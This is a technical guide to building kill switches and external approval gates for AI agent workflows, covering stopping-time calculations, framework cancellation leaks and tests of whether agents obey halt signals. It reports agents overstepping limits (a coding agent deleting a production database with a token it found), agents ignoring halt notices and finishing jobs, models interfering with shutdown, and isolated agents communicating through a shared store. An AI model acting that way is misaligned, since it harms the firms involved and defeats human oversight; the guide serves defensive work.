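# Kill switches for autonomous AI workflows: how to build an override that isolates an agent within seconds

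## What a kill switch has to stop

A kill switch stops a machine in an emergency, when the ordinary way of shutting it down is too slow or has failed. Escalators, lathes and petrol pumps have one. Companies that let AI agents place orders, release software and answer customers need something similar. An *agent* is an AI model joined to software that lets it act through tools. Its *effects* are the changes it causes outside itself, such as a payment, a code deployment or a sent message. An *override* is any command from outside the agent that takes precedence over it. A person can use an override to pause, limit, redirect or kill the agent. The *kill switch* is the override that removes all of an agent's ability to cause effects.

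Ordinary business software has less need of a kill switch because its designers fixed in advance what it can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that finds the firm's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the invoices keep moving. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised a new contract. Conventional software would have stopped because it had no rule for renewing the subscription. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on security when agents delegate work, the difference arises because an agent's sequence of actions emerges as it runs, partly from documents and messages that nobody has vetted.

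### An agent that buys office supplies

A firm might use an agent to reorder office supplies, with a timer program that starts it at nine every morning. The agent's *model* is a large language model, typically run by another company on its own servers, that only takes in and produces text. The *harness* is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and accounts and runs its loop. The harness sends the model the morning's stock count, and the model answers with a structured request, in effect "order 40 boxes of A4 from supplier B". The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's next input, and repeats the loop until the job is done. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise describes a model that plans and reasons, and a harness that turns the model's output into actions and the outcomes back into input.

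The *tools* are the operations the harness can call on: read the stock sheet, search a catalogue, place an order, pay, send an email. Most of them need *credentials*, the passwords, keys and tokens that open an account or service. One morning's run can leave several credentials live at once, because in the arrangement OpenAI describes, a token for the whole task is used to obtain narrower, short-lived credentials for particular resources. *Network connections* carry the requests out, and traffic leaving the agent's environment is called *egress*. The *queued work* in this firm consists of orders above €500, which wait in a list that a separate program submits on the hour. The agent also hands part of the task, in this case printer cartridges, to a second agent, called a *sub-agent*, which runs on a different vendor's model and holds a copy of the ordering token. Sub-agents may delegate further,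 as *Bounded Agents* points out, so the firm may not know how many it has.

Suppose the stock feed breaks overnight and shows zero stock for every item. At 9:02 the agent places its first wrong order. At 9:10 someone in accounts notices a run of confirmation emails and blocks the firm's access to the model, so it stops producing text for the firm.

The 9:02 order still goes ahead because the payment provider has already accepted the charge. It is past its *commit point*, the moment after which the agent's side can no longer withdraw an effect on its own, so only the supplier or the payment provider can reverse it. At 9:11 the harness retries an order that had timed out. The model wrote that request before the block, so the harness can resend it without the model, and the token still works. The cartridge sub-agent keeps running because its model comes from somewhere else. At 10:00 the queue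 program, which never had any connection to the model, submits eleven large orders.

Engineers who build kill switches care about *stopping time*, the time between the first harmful action and the last effect. In this case it is 58 minutes, even if the block itself took a second.

In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) writes that a model asked to send an email "emits a request and nothing more"; the program that holds the account sends the email. That program is conventional software, so conventional measures will stop it whatever text the model produces.

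### The four things to cut

OpenAI separates two of those measures. Ending a task may leave another service holding a valid token, and revoking a credential does not halt work already underway, so responders need to be able to do both. The office-supplies case shows the need for two more, so a kill switch has to cut four things: effects, credentials, network and process.

Cutting effects requires a *gate*, a component outside the agent that must admit each effect before it happens. In this firm, it would stand in front of the supplier accounts and the payment provider, so the queue program's orders would also have to pass through it. If every path to an effect ran through the gate, a condition security engineers call *complete mediation*, closing the gate would be enough by itself. But a firm can seldom be sure of this, because somebody may have added a tool last month or left a card number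 saved in a browser the agent can open. The other three cuts are mainly for the paths that nobody listed.

*Revocation* means making an issued credential stop working. It disables every copy, including copies the responder doesn't know about. Blocking the network cuts off even a process whose credential is missing from the inventory, provided the process runs inside the environment the block surrounds. The block also has to cover connections among agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test communicated through a shared store of software components, which they were meant to read but not modify. Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent, and adds this channel as another that his list had missed.

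Killing the process stops the agent's loop and any damage it could do without an account or a connection. For example, an agent confined to a sandbox (an environment walled off from the rest of the system) can still delete the files inside it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats this as a failure of permissions inside an intact sandbox. A process can also break out of its sandbox, and then no approval rule can control it. Sandboxing and permission rules fail independently, which is a fair argument for using both.

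| Cut | What it stops in the office-supplies case | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | New orders from the harness, the sub-agent and the queue program | Anything on a path around the gate |
| Credentials | The 9:11 retry and the sub-agent's orders, which use the same token | The queue program, if it has its own account |
| Network | Every call to a supplier from inside the agent's environment | The queue program on another server; damage to local files |
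| Process | The loop, its retries and any sub-agent on the kill list | Tokens in other hands; tomorrow's nine o'clock start |

None of the four recalls the payment made at 9:02. Perez calls such completed effects the blind spot of stopping. Perez also counts sent messages, placed orders and changed records among them, even when the records are in systems the firm owns.

Each cut also has a *stop scope*, which is how much one command stops: a single call, a session, an agent, a class of agents or all of them. OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest affected authority to preserve useful work. That works only if the responder knows which authority is affected, and at 9:10 nobody in accounts has heard of the cartridge sub-agent. For a purchasing agent, where a wide stop loses only a morning's orders, stopping too much seems better than stopping too little.

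### What the design borrows from machinery

Machine builders distinguish an emergency stop from a normal shutdown, which follows an orderly sequence and leaves the machine undamaged. Designers of emergency stops accept some damage in exchange for speed, and they assume that the user may be panicking. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, a single human action triggers the stop, which overrides all other functions. Perez describes both kinds of stop on escalators. A "glide stop" slows the steps gently for routine halts, while the red button halts them at once and can throw riders off balance.

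A normal software shutdown is a request for the harness to finish the current order, save its records and exit, so it depends on the harness still working properly. An emergency shutdown is a single command that takes effect whether or not anything inside the agent responds. Someone or something has to notice the trouble first, which is why factories use emergency stop buttons in addition to fixed guards, not in place of them. In an agent workflow, the guards are spending limits and narrow permissions.

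A kill switch can act more or less abruptly. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories, and each has a fairly close equivalent in software.

Category 0 removes power at once. For an agent, this means closing the gate, revoking the tokens, blocking the network and killing the processes without warning. It is the fastest option, but it can leave tasks half-finished. If the kill happens after the supplier has accepted an order but before the harness has recorded it, the order will be missing from the firm's books, and the agent may well buy the same paper again when it restarts.

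Category 1 is a controlled stop followed by the removal of power. In software, the gate immediately blocks new effects, the harness gets a few seconds to record what it has done, and then a timer outside the agent kills everything, whether or not the harness has finished. The timer is essential because without it, a harness that hangs during cleanup would never stop, and the firm would again be relying on the harness to comply.

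Category 2 is a controlled stop with the power left on. The equivalent for an agent is a pause: the process stays in memory and the credentials stay valid, but the harness takes no further steps. A pause is quick to reverse and preserves the evidence of what went wrong. It is an override but not a kill switch, because the agent could still act if the pause mechanism failed.

The choice between these depends on the condition in which the stop leaves the workflow. Perez's example is a chemical plant, where cutting the power abruptly can release the gas the operators wanted to contain, so they must shut the plant down in a set order. Similarly, an agent's scheduled tasks and sent instructions can remain active after a halt, and a clean stop has to close each of them. The stop should leave the workflow in a *safe state*, a condition in which waiting causes no further harm. This state is easier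 to describe for office supplies than for some other workflows: no new order leaves, a person has a list of the orders already accepted, and at worst the printer runs out of paper.

Machinery also offers a model for the case in which nobody presses the switch. A fail-safe design goes into a harmless state when it breaks. Air pressure holds a truck's brakes off, so if the system loses its air, springs push them on. Software can similarly *fail closed*, which means it denies action when it cannot reach the component that grants permission. If the gate loses contact with the list of stopped agents, it refuses orders until the list comes back. This causes some false alarms. Factory emergency buttons are wired so that a broken wire counts as a press, and a network fault will likewise sometimes halt a healthy agent. Failing closed is also not always safe. A door lock that stays shut in a power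 cut protects the building's contents but traps the people inside if there is a fire.

A dead man's switch stops the machine when the operator lets go. US law requires the blades of a walk-behind mower to stop within three seconds after the user releases the handle. The equivalent for agents is the *lease*, permission to act that expires unless it is renewed every few seconds. This kind of switch fails if it stays pressed after the operator is incapacitated. In 2003 a train driver south of Sydney died of a heart attack at the controls, and his slumped body kept the pedal pressed. A lease fails in the same way if a script renews it without checking on the agent.

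### An operator's stop and a model shutdown

Public debate often uses "AI kill switch" differently, to mean the power of a developer or a government to shut down a model for everybody. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. The AI Kill Switch Act concerns this sort of power. The bill's sponsor was still seeking its passage in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

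Shutting down a model is a poor substitute for an operator's own kill switch. For a firm whose purchasing agent ran on Fable 5, the model's withdrawal would have had much the same effect as the block at 9:10. The model would have stopped producing text, but the retry and the ten o'clock queue would still have gone ahead. The firm can also kill its own agent completely without interrupting the model's service to other customers.

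Control of Perez's six sites is divided along the same line. The model and the servers it runs on typically belong to the model provider, and the processors and power supply beneath them to others. The firm that deploys the agent controls the connections to tools and services and the server that runs the harness, sometimes through a cloud company. The firm can make all four cuts from those two places.

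It is hard to say how often deployers lack the means to stop a system. Perez used two language models to code some 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. Among autonomous systems, he found 35 cases in which a stop was possible but absent, and in 30 of those the missing element was technical capacity, not legal authority. Only six of the 30 involved software agents and most of the others involved vehicles and robots, so the figure is weak evidence about purchasing software.

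The division shifts again when a firm rents the whole agent and not just the model. With what OpenAI calls a platform-managed agent, the provider runs the harness, so the firm can kill the agent's process only through whatever control the provider offers. The firm still decides which systems the agent may reach and how much authority it has. It therefore needs to know who can make each of the four cuts, and how fast. If the office-supplies agent ran on such a platform, the quickest cut the firm could make itself might be to freeze the company card.

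## Setting the stopping time

How fast a kill switch must be depends on what the agent can do and how quickly it can do it. If the office-supplies firm took a minute to stop its agent, it might end up with one extra order of paper. An agent with permission to delete a database can do so in a single request, so a minute is far too long. A team therefore lists its agents first and uses the list to work out the required speed.

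### The inventory

OpenAI advises firms to keep an inventory of every agent, pilots included. For each one it records an accountable owner, a business purpose, the systems and data the agent can reach and the actions it can take. A kill switch needs a little more detail, because somebody will have to act on the list in a hurry. The entry for the office-supplies agent might look like this:

| Field | Office-supplies agent | Why the responder needs it |
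|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of purchasing | Knows what a stop will interrupt |
| Credentials | Ordering token, payment token, email password, card number saved in the browser | Each one needs its own revocation |
| Tools | Stock sheet, catalogue search, orders, payments, email | Each one may be a path to an effect |
| Running places | Harness server, timer program, queue program's server | These are the places to kill processes and block the network |
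| Sub-agents | Printer cartridges, on another vendor's model | Blocking the main agent's model leaves this one running |
| Worst single effect | An order of any size, through the queue | No switch can bring the loss below this |

The credentials line should cover every credential the agent could find where it runs, including tokens that nobody meant it to have. The tools line goes out of date, since an update may let a read-only connector write. OpenAI recommends blocking such new actions until the owner has reviewed them. If the firm cannot count its sub-agents, it can at least limit them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes caps on how many may run at once and how often they may call other services, plus a time limit after which an orphaned sub-agent shuts down.

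The last line takes the most thought. OpenAI's term *maximum completed effect* means the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before somebody or something independent of it has to make another decision. The office-supplies firm queues orders above €500, but the queue program submits them when a timer runs out, without anyone checking them. Since this involves no independent decision, the maximum completed effect is an order of whatever size the supplier will accept.

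The maximum completed effect can also be worse than the effect of any single call. An agent might read a customer's file with one tool and email it to a stranger with another, although neither tool looks dangerous in the inventory. Teams should assess tools in combination as well as individually.

### Where the time goes

Stopping time has four parts:

stopping time = detection + decision + propagation + completion of actions in flight

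*Detection* runs from the first harmful action until a person or a monitor notices it. *Decision* is the time spent choosing to stop, including time spent looking for someone with the authority. *Propagation* is the time the stop command takes to reach every gate, server and credential issuer. *Actions in flight* are those already under way when the command arrives.

Detection took eight of the office-supplies firm's 58 minutes, and the decision and the block took seconds. The rest was spent on work that the block did not reach, so a faster block would have saved almost no time.

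Software can make the decision and propagation stages very short. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containment in groups of agents, reports median times of 0.40 to 0.45 seconds from an alert to the first decision, and about 40 milliseconds for confirmation. The slowest decision took 14.59 seconds, so a team that budgets by the median will sometimes miss its target. The measurements start at the alert, so they exclude detection time. Containment covers only the channels that run through the system's own gateway and local control programs.

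Actions already under way are harder to cut short. *Airlock* also compares agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build harnesses. When someone cancels a run in Microsoft's AutoGen, the framework cancels tools running in the background, but a tool that the program is waiting for will finish. In Semantic Kernel, also from Microsoft, agents that have already received a message keep working. CrewAI has limits on time and on the number of steps, but no stop command. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) confirmed that a run's actions can still take effect after a framework has reported a cancellation or a timeout.

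The team should measure this last part at the receiving end, in the supplier's order book or the database, because the harness's log may be wrong. Before any test, the team can roughly estimate the time as the longest any tool may take, including retries, or the interval of the slowest queue, whichever is longer. For the office-supplies firm, that estimate would be an hour.

### From time to loss

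A stopping time means little until the team knows what it costs. A simple estimate is:

loss = the greater of *E* and the lesser of (*r* × *s* × *T*) and *C*

Here *r* is the rate of harmful effects, *s* is the average size of each, *T* is the stopping time and *C* is any hard cap on the total. *E* is the largest single irreversible effect, which acts as a floor.

Suppose the office-supplies agent places one wrong €200 order a minute. Over 58 minutes, the firm would lose €11,600. A €3,000 daily limit on the company card would cap that loss at €3,000, even if nobody noticed the orders. But if the agent can also commit the firm to a €9,000 annual contract by email, where the card limit does not apply, the floor is €9,000 however fast the switch works. The formula is only approximate, because an agent that signed the contract and also kept ordering would cost the firm both amounts.

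A cap counts as hard only if something outside the agent enforces it. OpenAI recommends placing each limit as close as possible to the effect, so the payment system should refuse a charge above the threshold. An instruction telling the agent to spend no more than €3,000 is not a hard cap, so it does not belong in the formula.

The formula is more useful in reverse. The firm divides the loss it can accept by *r* × *s* to get the target time. If it can accept €1,000, the target is five minutes. If ten sub-agents can order at once, the target drops to 30 seconds. With detection at eight minutes, the firm would miss both targets before anyone used the switch.

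The firm could pay for faster detection, but slowing the agent down is cheaper. If the agent can place only one order every ten minutes, the target stopping time becomes 50 minutes, and a firm that reorders paper once a morning would hardly notice the limit.

The formula should use the fastest rate that the tools allow rather than the agent's normal pace, because an agent can write and run a short program that works at the speed of the computer. Two incidents from 2026 show how much this choice matters and the point beyond which it makes no difference.

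### PocketOS: one call

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and backups with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, the storage area that holds a database.

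The agent used a token from a file unrelated to its task. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, and Crane said he didn't know it could also delete volumes, Financial Express reported. When critics said he had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age. An inventory of only the credentials PocketOS meant the agent to use would have missed this token. Crane also said the company had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration, but they did not prevent the deletion.

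Crane put the time at nine seconds. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives no duration, but it confirms that the call carried a valid token with access to the whole account, and that the deletion ran immediately with no way to undo it. The exact figure hardly matters for setting a stopping time, because there was only one harmful action, and even a one-second switch would have been too late once Railway's system had accepted the call.

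A monitor might have detected the agent picking up a token from an unrelated file. That would have been useful, but it would have prevented the harmful action rather than stopped it, and the stopping time starts only when the harmful action begins.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible, and the newest backup he could restore himself was three months old. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that by 27 April he had announced that PocketOS had its data back, apparently in full. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), Railway's chief executive said the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact.

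A team should count an effect as reversible only if it controls a way to reverse the effect and has tried it. By that standard, the PocketOS deletion was irreversible, even though the data luckily came back. Eleven days before that incident, another Railway customer lost a volume through the same call. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told the customer that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

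### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files of live work in 103 seconds (Infobae, *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos*, 2026). The developer had given the agent eleven repair tasks, and it completed ten correctly. The last task was to clear out a test area and rebuild it. That area contained 614 Windows *junctions*, folders that look ordinary but lead to another place on the disk. The agent's cleanup followed them and deleted the live files.

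Rounded to 48,000 files, the loss averaged about 466 a second. Stopping at 10 seconds would have limited it to about 4,660 files, and stopping at 60 seconds to about 28,000. The switch's speed matters a great deal here because the harm consists of thousands of small effects, and stopping one second sooner saves several hundred files.

These estimates assume that the agent deleted live files at a steady rate. It deleted about 55,550 files in all, including some 7,300 that it was supposed to delete. If the 103 seconds cover the whole operation, it deleted about 540 files a second. At that rate, the 7,300 files would have taken 13 or 14 seconds, so if the agent had deleted them first, a stop at 10 seconds would have saved all the live files. If it had deleted the live files first, about 5,400 of them would have been gone by then.

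Files also differ in value. The deletion damaged the store where Git, the version-control program, kept earlier versions of the developer's files. The index still listed thousands of file names, but part of the data needed to restore those files was gone, and the developer had no remote copy. A stop at 10 seconds might have come too late to save the Git store, or it might have saved the store and made most of the other losses repairable.

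Nobody could have met the 10-second target by hand, because the developer learned of the problem only when the agent reported it, after the damage. Even someone who is watching may be too slow. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how developer Sebastien Guillemot stopped a runaway deletion himself, but not in time. He later recovered most of the data from other records. With an automatic system as fast as *Airlock*'s median, decision and propagation would take about half a second. That would leave nine and a half seconds for actions in flight and for detection, which would depend on how well a monitor could tell a runaway cleanup from an intended one.

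Both incidents are known largely from the users' own accounts, though Railway has confirmed the PocketOS call and the recovery. The report of the 48,000 deleted files comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, as TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* notes. An ordinary computer could plausibly delete files at that rate, so the example is still useful for planning, but it is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen.

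### Holds, delays and caps

A fast switch can limit harm that builds up from many small actions, such as file deletions, modest purchases, messages to customers or the unwanted share orders that Knight Capital's trading software sent in 2012. It cannot limit the harm from a single large payment, signed contract, deleted database or leak of customer records, so these need protection that is in place before the agent acts.

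In a *hold*, the gate keeps the effect waiting until somebody approves it. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane called for confirmations that an agent could not complete by itself, and suggested typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing the name would be a weak check, because an agent that can call the deletion command can probably type the name too. Email is no better if the agent can read the inbox. A message to a phone that the agent cannot access is safer.

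Holds take up people's time, and *Risks and Controls* warns that a high volume of agent activity tires supervisors and makes them too trusting, so a firm has to choose which actions to hold. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes five classes of action, R0 to R4, according to how the firm could recover from each. By default, its gate holds R2 to R4 actions for approval and leaves R0 and R1 to the firm's existing rules. The firm has to supply the backups and recovery commands itself, so a classification is only as reliable as they are. The paper also warns against using reversibility as a substitute for severity, because an action that the firm can later compensate for may do serious harm in the meantime.

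Some effects can be made reversible with preparation. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that share systems, describes tools that save whatever an undo would need before they act, and keep a script that can restore the earlier state. Before deleting a database, for instance, such a tool copies its contents. The copy must be stored where the agent cannot delete it, unlike in the Git store. The method does not work for external emails or payments, which *CoAgent* classes as unrecoverable. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) adds public posts, blockchain transactions and deletions from remote storage that the agent's own system does not control.

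A *delay* moves the commit point later. After the PocketOS incident, Railway made volumes deleted through its programming interface recoverable for 48 hours (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). Abdelwahab describes the company's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Previously, customers had no time to stop such a deletion.

But the delay has to cover every way of deleting data. Railway's dashboard already had a 48-hour window in April, and the agent's call bypassed it. In another support thread, *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, a customer called Subham lost a whole project through a command-line deletion. Railway replied that the window applied only to deletions from the dashboard.

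The office-supplies firm already had a delay but didn't use it. Anyone could have cancelled the large orders during the 50 minutes after the block if the kill switch had covered the queue.

Caps work even when detection fails completely. They suit purchases and messages, where the firm can estimate normal daily volume. They help less with deletions, because an agent limited to deleting one database a day can still delete the most important one.

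### Target times

Each stopping time in the table below is the loss a firm accepts divided by the worst rate of loss. The rates and losses are illustrative, except for the reported file-deletion rate, and a team should replace them with its own. Its target should cover the whole stopping time, not just the time the switch takes.

| Kind of effect | Worst rate | Loss accepted | Target stopping time | Protection needed beforehand |
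|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software release in stages | One stage every 10 minutes | One stage | 10 minutes | A way back to the previous version |
| Edits to internal records | 10 a second | 3,000 records | 5 minutes | Snapshot outside the agent's reach |
| Small purchases | One €200 order a minute | €1,000 | 5 minutes | Daily spending cap |
| Messages to customers | One a second | 30 messages | 30 seconds | Hourly cap on messages |
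| Deletion of working files | 466 a second | 4,660 files | 10 seconds, with an automatic trigger | Snapshot outside the agent's reach |
| Deletion of a database, with a 48-hour delay | One call | None | Under 48 hours | The same delay on every path |
| Deletion of a database without a delay, large payment, signed contract, leak of sensitive data | One call | None | No stopping time is short enough | Hold until someone other than the agent approves |

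## Putting the gate outside the agent

A hold needs a component that can block an action until a person approves it, and a kill switch needs one that can block all actions at once. A firm can ask the model to stop, rely on the controls built into its agent framework, or run a separate program between the agent and the accounts it acts on. The first two are easier to set up, but whether they work depends on the model and on how the framework schedules its tools.

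### Asking the model to stop

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposed the Recuse Signal, a standard message for telling agents to stop, and measured how many agents obeyed it. A server shows the signal as a line of text to any agent that connects, much as a website uses a robots.txt file to ask search engines to keep out. The line contains one of four instructions: *deny* (leave), *throttle* (slow down), *warn* (take note and carry on) or *halt* (stop the current task).

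Munirathinam tested the signal at login by having agents built on five models connect to a server for a harmless job, with 20 trials of each instruction per model. When given a deny notice, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Llama-3.3-70B registered the notice in only three trials and carried on in all three. With no notice, the agents finished the job in 98 of 100 trials, so the notice caused the withdrawals. The milder instructions had little effect. Throttle slowed none of the agents, and no agent passed a warning on to its operator.

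In a smaller test, GPT-4o also ignored the deny notice in four out of five trials when Munirathinam told it that the server's owner had authorised the job. That may well be the right behaviour for an authorised agent, but it means anyone who can write the agent's instructions can override the notice.

Stopping an agent in the middle of a job proved harder. The agents were checking a server's health, which takes several commands, and the halt arrived after the first or second. It appeared in the output of the agent's command in half the trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of the 40 trials, and ran about two and a half more commands on average. They never mentioned the halt when it was in the command output, but when it came as a message, they acknowledged it every time and still finished the job.

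Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better on the same set-up, stopping in 16 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. The job was short, so some agents may have been finishing it rather than ignoring the halt. The three models tested mid-task date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A firm that relied on such a request would have to test its own model and retest it whenever the provider updated it. In other experiments, some models have interfered with the mechanism meant to shut them down.

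Munirathinam describes the signal as a cooperative control and "not a security boundary". The paper also tested a backstop, a small program in the harness that scanned every tool result for the halt line and ended the agent's loop when it found one. The program stopped all 120 runs across six models, whereas only 23% of runs stopped when the decision was left to the model. Munirathinam points out that this result follows from the design, because the model never gets a turn in which to decide to continue. But the program can end only the loop it is part of, and it can't act until a tool result arrives.

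### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Agent frameworks have their own stop controls, usually an approval step, a cancel command and a timeout. Some harnesses add permission rules. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes one such harness, which checks each action the model proposes before carrying it out, but the paper claims no formal safety guarantees. All these controls work without the model's cooperation, but only if the framework holds back every action it has already started or scheduled, which it often doesn't.

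The finding that effects can land after a reported cancellation comes from *Stop Means Stop*, in which the independent researcher Sajjad Khan tested six frameworks for four failures:

- **An action runs during an approval pause.** The agent starts two actions in the same step, and one of them has to wait for a person. The framework pauses that branch while the other carries on.
- **An effect happens twice on resume.** After the approval, the framework restarts the interrupted step from its beginning. If the step made a payment before asking for approval, the payment goes out again.
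- **An effect lands after cancellation.** The framework reports that the run has ended, but a tool that was already working finishes its job.
- **An effect lands after a timeout.** The deadline passes, and the tool finishes anyway.

Khan's tests used no AI model. Ordinary functions replaced the tools and logged each effect that would have happened. He decided in advance what would count as a failure. Each result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

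| Framework and version | Action runs during approval pause | Effect happens twice on resume | Effect lands after cancellation | Effect lands after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for tools on a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes, for tools on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes, for tools on a worker thread | Yes |
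| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, for tools on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Has no approval step before an action | Not tested | Yes | Yes, and the timeout error comes only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The framework cannot easily interrupt a worker thread, which is a second line of execution inside the same program. Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor to AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, still has the problem of tools that keep running after a cancellation. Neither LangGraph nor Microsoft's framework has a timeout for a whole run, and Khan imposed the deadline from the surrounding program.

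Some frameworks avoid some of the failures, which suggests better design could prevent them. Three frameworks retain completed work when they resume. OpenAI's kit rejects a timeout on any tool it couldn't interrupt, so a developer learns of the problem while building the agent.

The approval failure matters most because an operator who clicks "reject" reasonably believes that nothing has happened. Clicking faster doesn't help, because in every failing test the other action finished before the framework returned control to anyone who could approve or reject. In one demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

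Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval step, to find out which actions run during the pause for approval. All 577 actions scheduled for the same round as the approval step ran. None of the 363 actions after the approval on the same path ran, nor did any of the 331 actions on other branches that were scheduled for a later round. A developer can therefore protect an action by placing it after the approval on the same path, where it cannot start until someone answers. This is worth doing, but the placement has to be correct in every workflow and remain correct after every change.

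### How often the approval pause leaks

With live models, the leak depends on whether the model requests a sensitive action and another action at the same time. Khan connected four models to LangGraph and ran each 300 times across three tasks. Whenever a model made such a parallel request, the sensitive action went through during the pause. This happened in 215 of the 1,200 runs, including 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama-3.3-70B and 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek's model never made one.

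The live runs mainly measure how often models make parallel requests on Khan's chosen tasks, not how often the problem occurs in a working business. He wrote the tasks himself and picked the three most likely to cause a leak. He also put the approval pause on one branch of the workflow and the sensitive action on another, a layout that had already proved unsafe in the random workflows.

They seem to do so less on ordinary work. Khan recorded two models on customer-service episodes from τ-bench, a benchmark written by other researchers. The models tended to look things up in parallel and then act one step at a time. None of the 71 batches that contained a sensitive call also contained a harmless lookup, the combination behind the 215 leaks. However, GPT-4o put two or more changes into the same batch nine times out of 52, while Claude never did.

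Khan calls the gap latent, and a change of task can expose it. When he gave GPT-4o tasks with two independent effects, such as deploying software and announcing the release, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. He found 13 public reports of stop controls failing, mostly because work was repeated after a resume or because the controls didn't support several approvals at once. Nobody in those reports described an action taking effect while they were still deciding whether to allow it.

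Khan works alone and built the remedy he recommends, so his results need replication. The framework results are easy to check because he has made the test programs available for review, and most run without access to any model. His estimates of how often models trigger the leak are less certain, since they depend on his tasks and on models that providers keep replacing.

A firm might instead move its agent to a *durable-execution engine*, software that records each completed step so that a workflow can survive a crash. Khan ran the same four tests on Temporal, a widely used engine. On resume, Temporal returned the recorded result of a completed step instead of running it again, so the effect was not repeated. The other three problems remained. An action on a parallel branch went ahead during an approval pause, and a tool finished its job after a timeout. A tool also finished after a cancellation,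 unless it checked in regularly with the engine. Temporal's documentation doesn't guarantee that a pause in one branch will stop the others, so this isn't a defect. But moving to such an engine won't by itself give a firm a kill switch.

### A refund at the gate

In all these cases the framework both schedules the actions and controls whether they may proceed. Khan's program, SoundGate, moves the permission check into a separate process. Each tool gets a *wrapper*, about 20 lines of code that request approval from SoundGate before the tool does anything in the outside world. The framework may still run its branches in the wrong order, but no action takes effect outside unless SoundGate has released it.

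The wrapper submits the identifier of the run, a key that names the effect, and a flag for whether a person has to approve it. The gate then goes through four checks in order:

1. If someone has stopped this run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this effect in this run, it refuses it as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected this effect, it refuses.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds it. Otherwise it records the effect as released and lets it through.

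The check for a stop comes first, so no approval can carry an effect past it.

Suppose a customer-service agent tries to refund €80 on order 1047 during a chat with the run ID 311. The wrapper submits the key "refund:1047", marked as needing approval, and the gate holds it. Meanwhile, the agent can keep reading the customer's file, because the gate controls only effects. A supervisor approves the refund, the gate records the release, and the wrapper sends the money through the payment provider. If the supervisor had rejected it, the gate would have refused every later request for that refund.

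If the harness crashes, restarts and repeats the step, the wrapper submits "refund:1047" again. The gate rejects it as a duplicate, so the customer receives €80 only once.

A few minutes later, the supervisor sees that the customer has talked the agent into refunding two more orders, and stops the run. Both refunds are still waiting for approval, so the gate drops them. A second later, a leftover worker thread submits a fourth refund, which the gate refuses because the run is on the stopped list. The thread can keep running, but it can't move any money. The gate can't reverse the first refund, for €80, because it has already passed its commit point.

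SoundGate's stop covers only a single run. The office-supplies agent starts a new run at nine every morning, and the gate would not treat that run as stopped. To work as a kill switch, the gate needs to check whether someone has stopped this agent, or all agents, before it checks the individual run.

If the harness generates a new key for each attempt, the gate cannot recognise a repeat, and the customer may get the refund twice. If the key is just "refund", the gate will block every refund after the first in that run. Khan suggests either naming the effect, as in "refund:1047", or computing the key from the details of the request. Naming the effect allows only one refund per order, so it would block a legitimate second part-refund. If the key is computed from the request, a retry that differs by one cent counts as a new refund.

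An approval should also cover the amount. The key "refund:1047" doesn't include it, so the wrapper could send €800 after a supervisor approved €80. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions before they run, requires an authorisation for the exact effect that the receiving system will apply. The supervisor would see the order, the amount and the recipient, and the gate would release only a refund that matches all three. For the same reason, the flag that determines whether an effect needs approval should come from the firm's settings and never from text the model writes.

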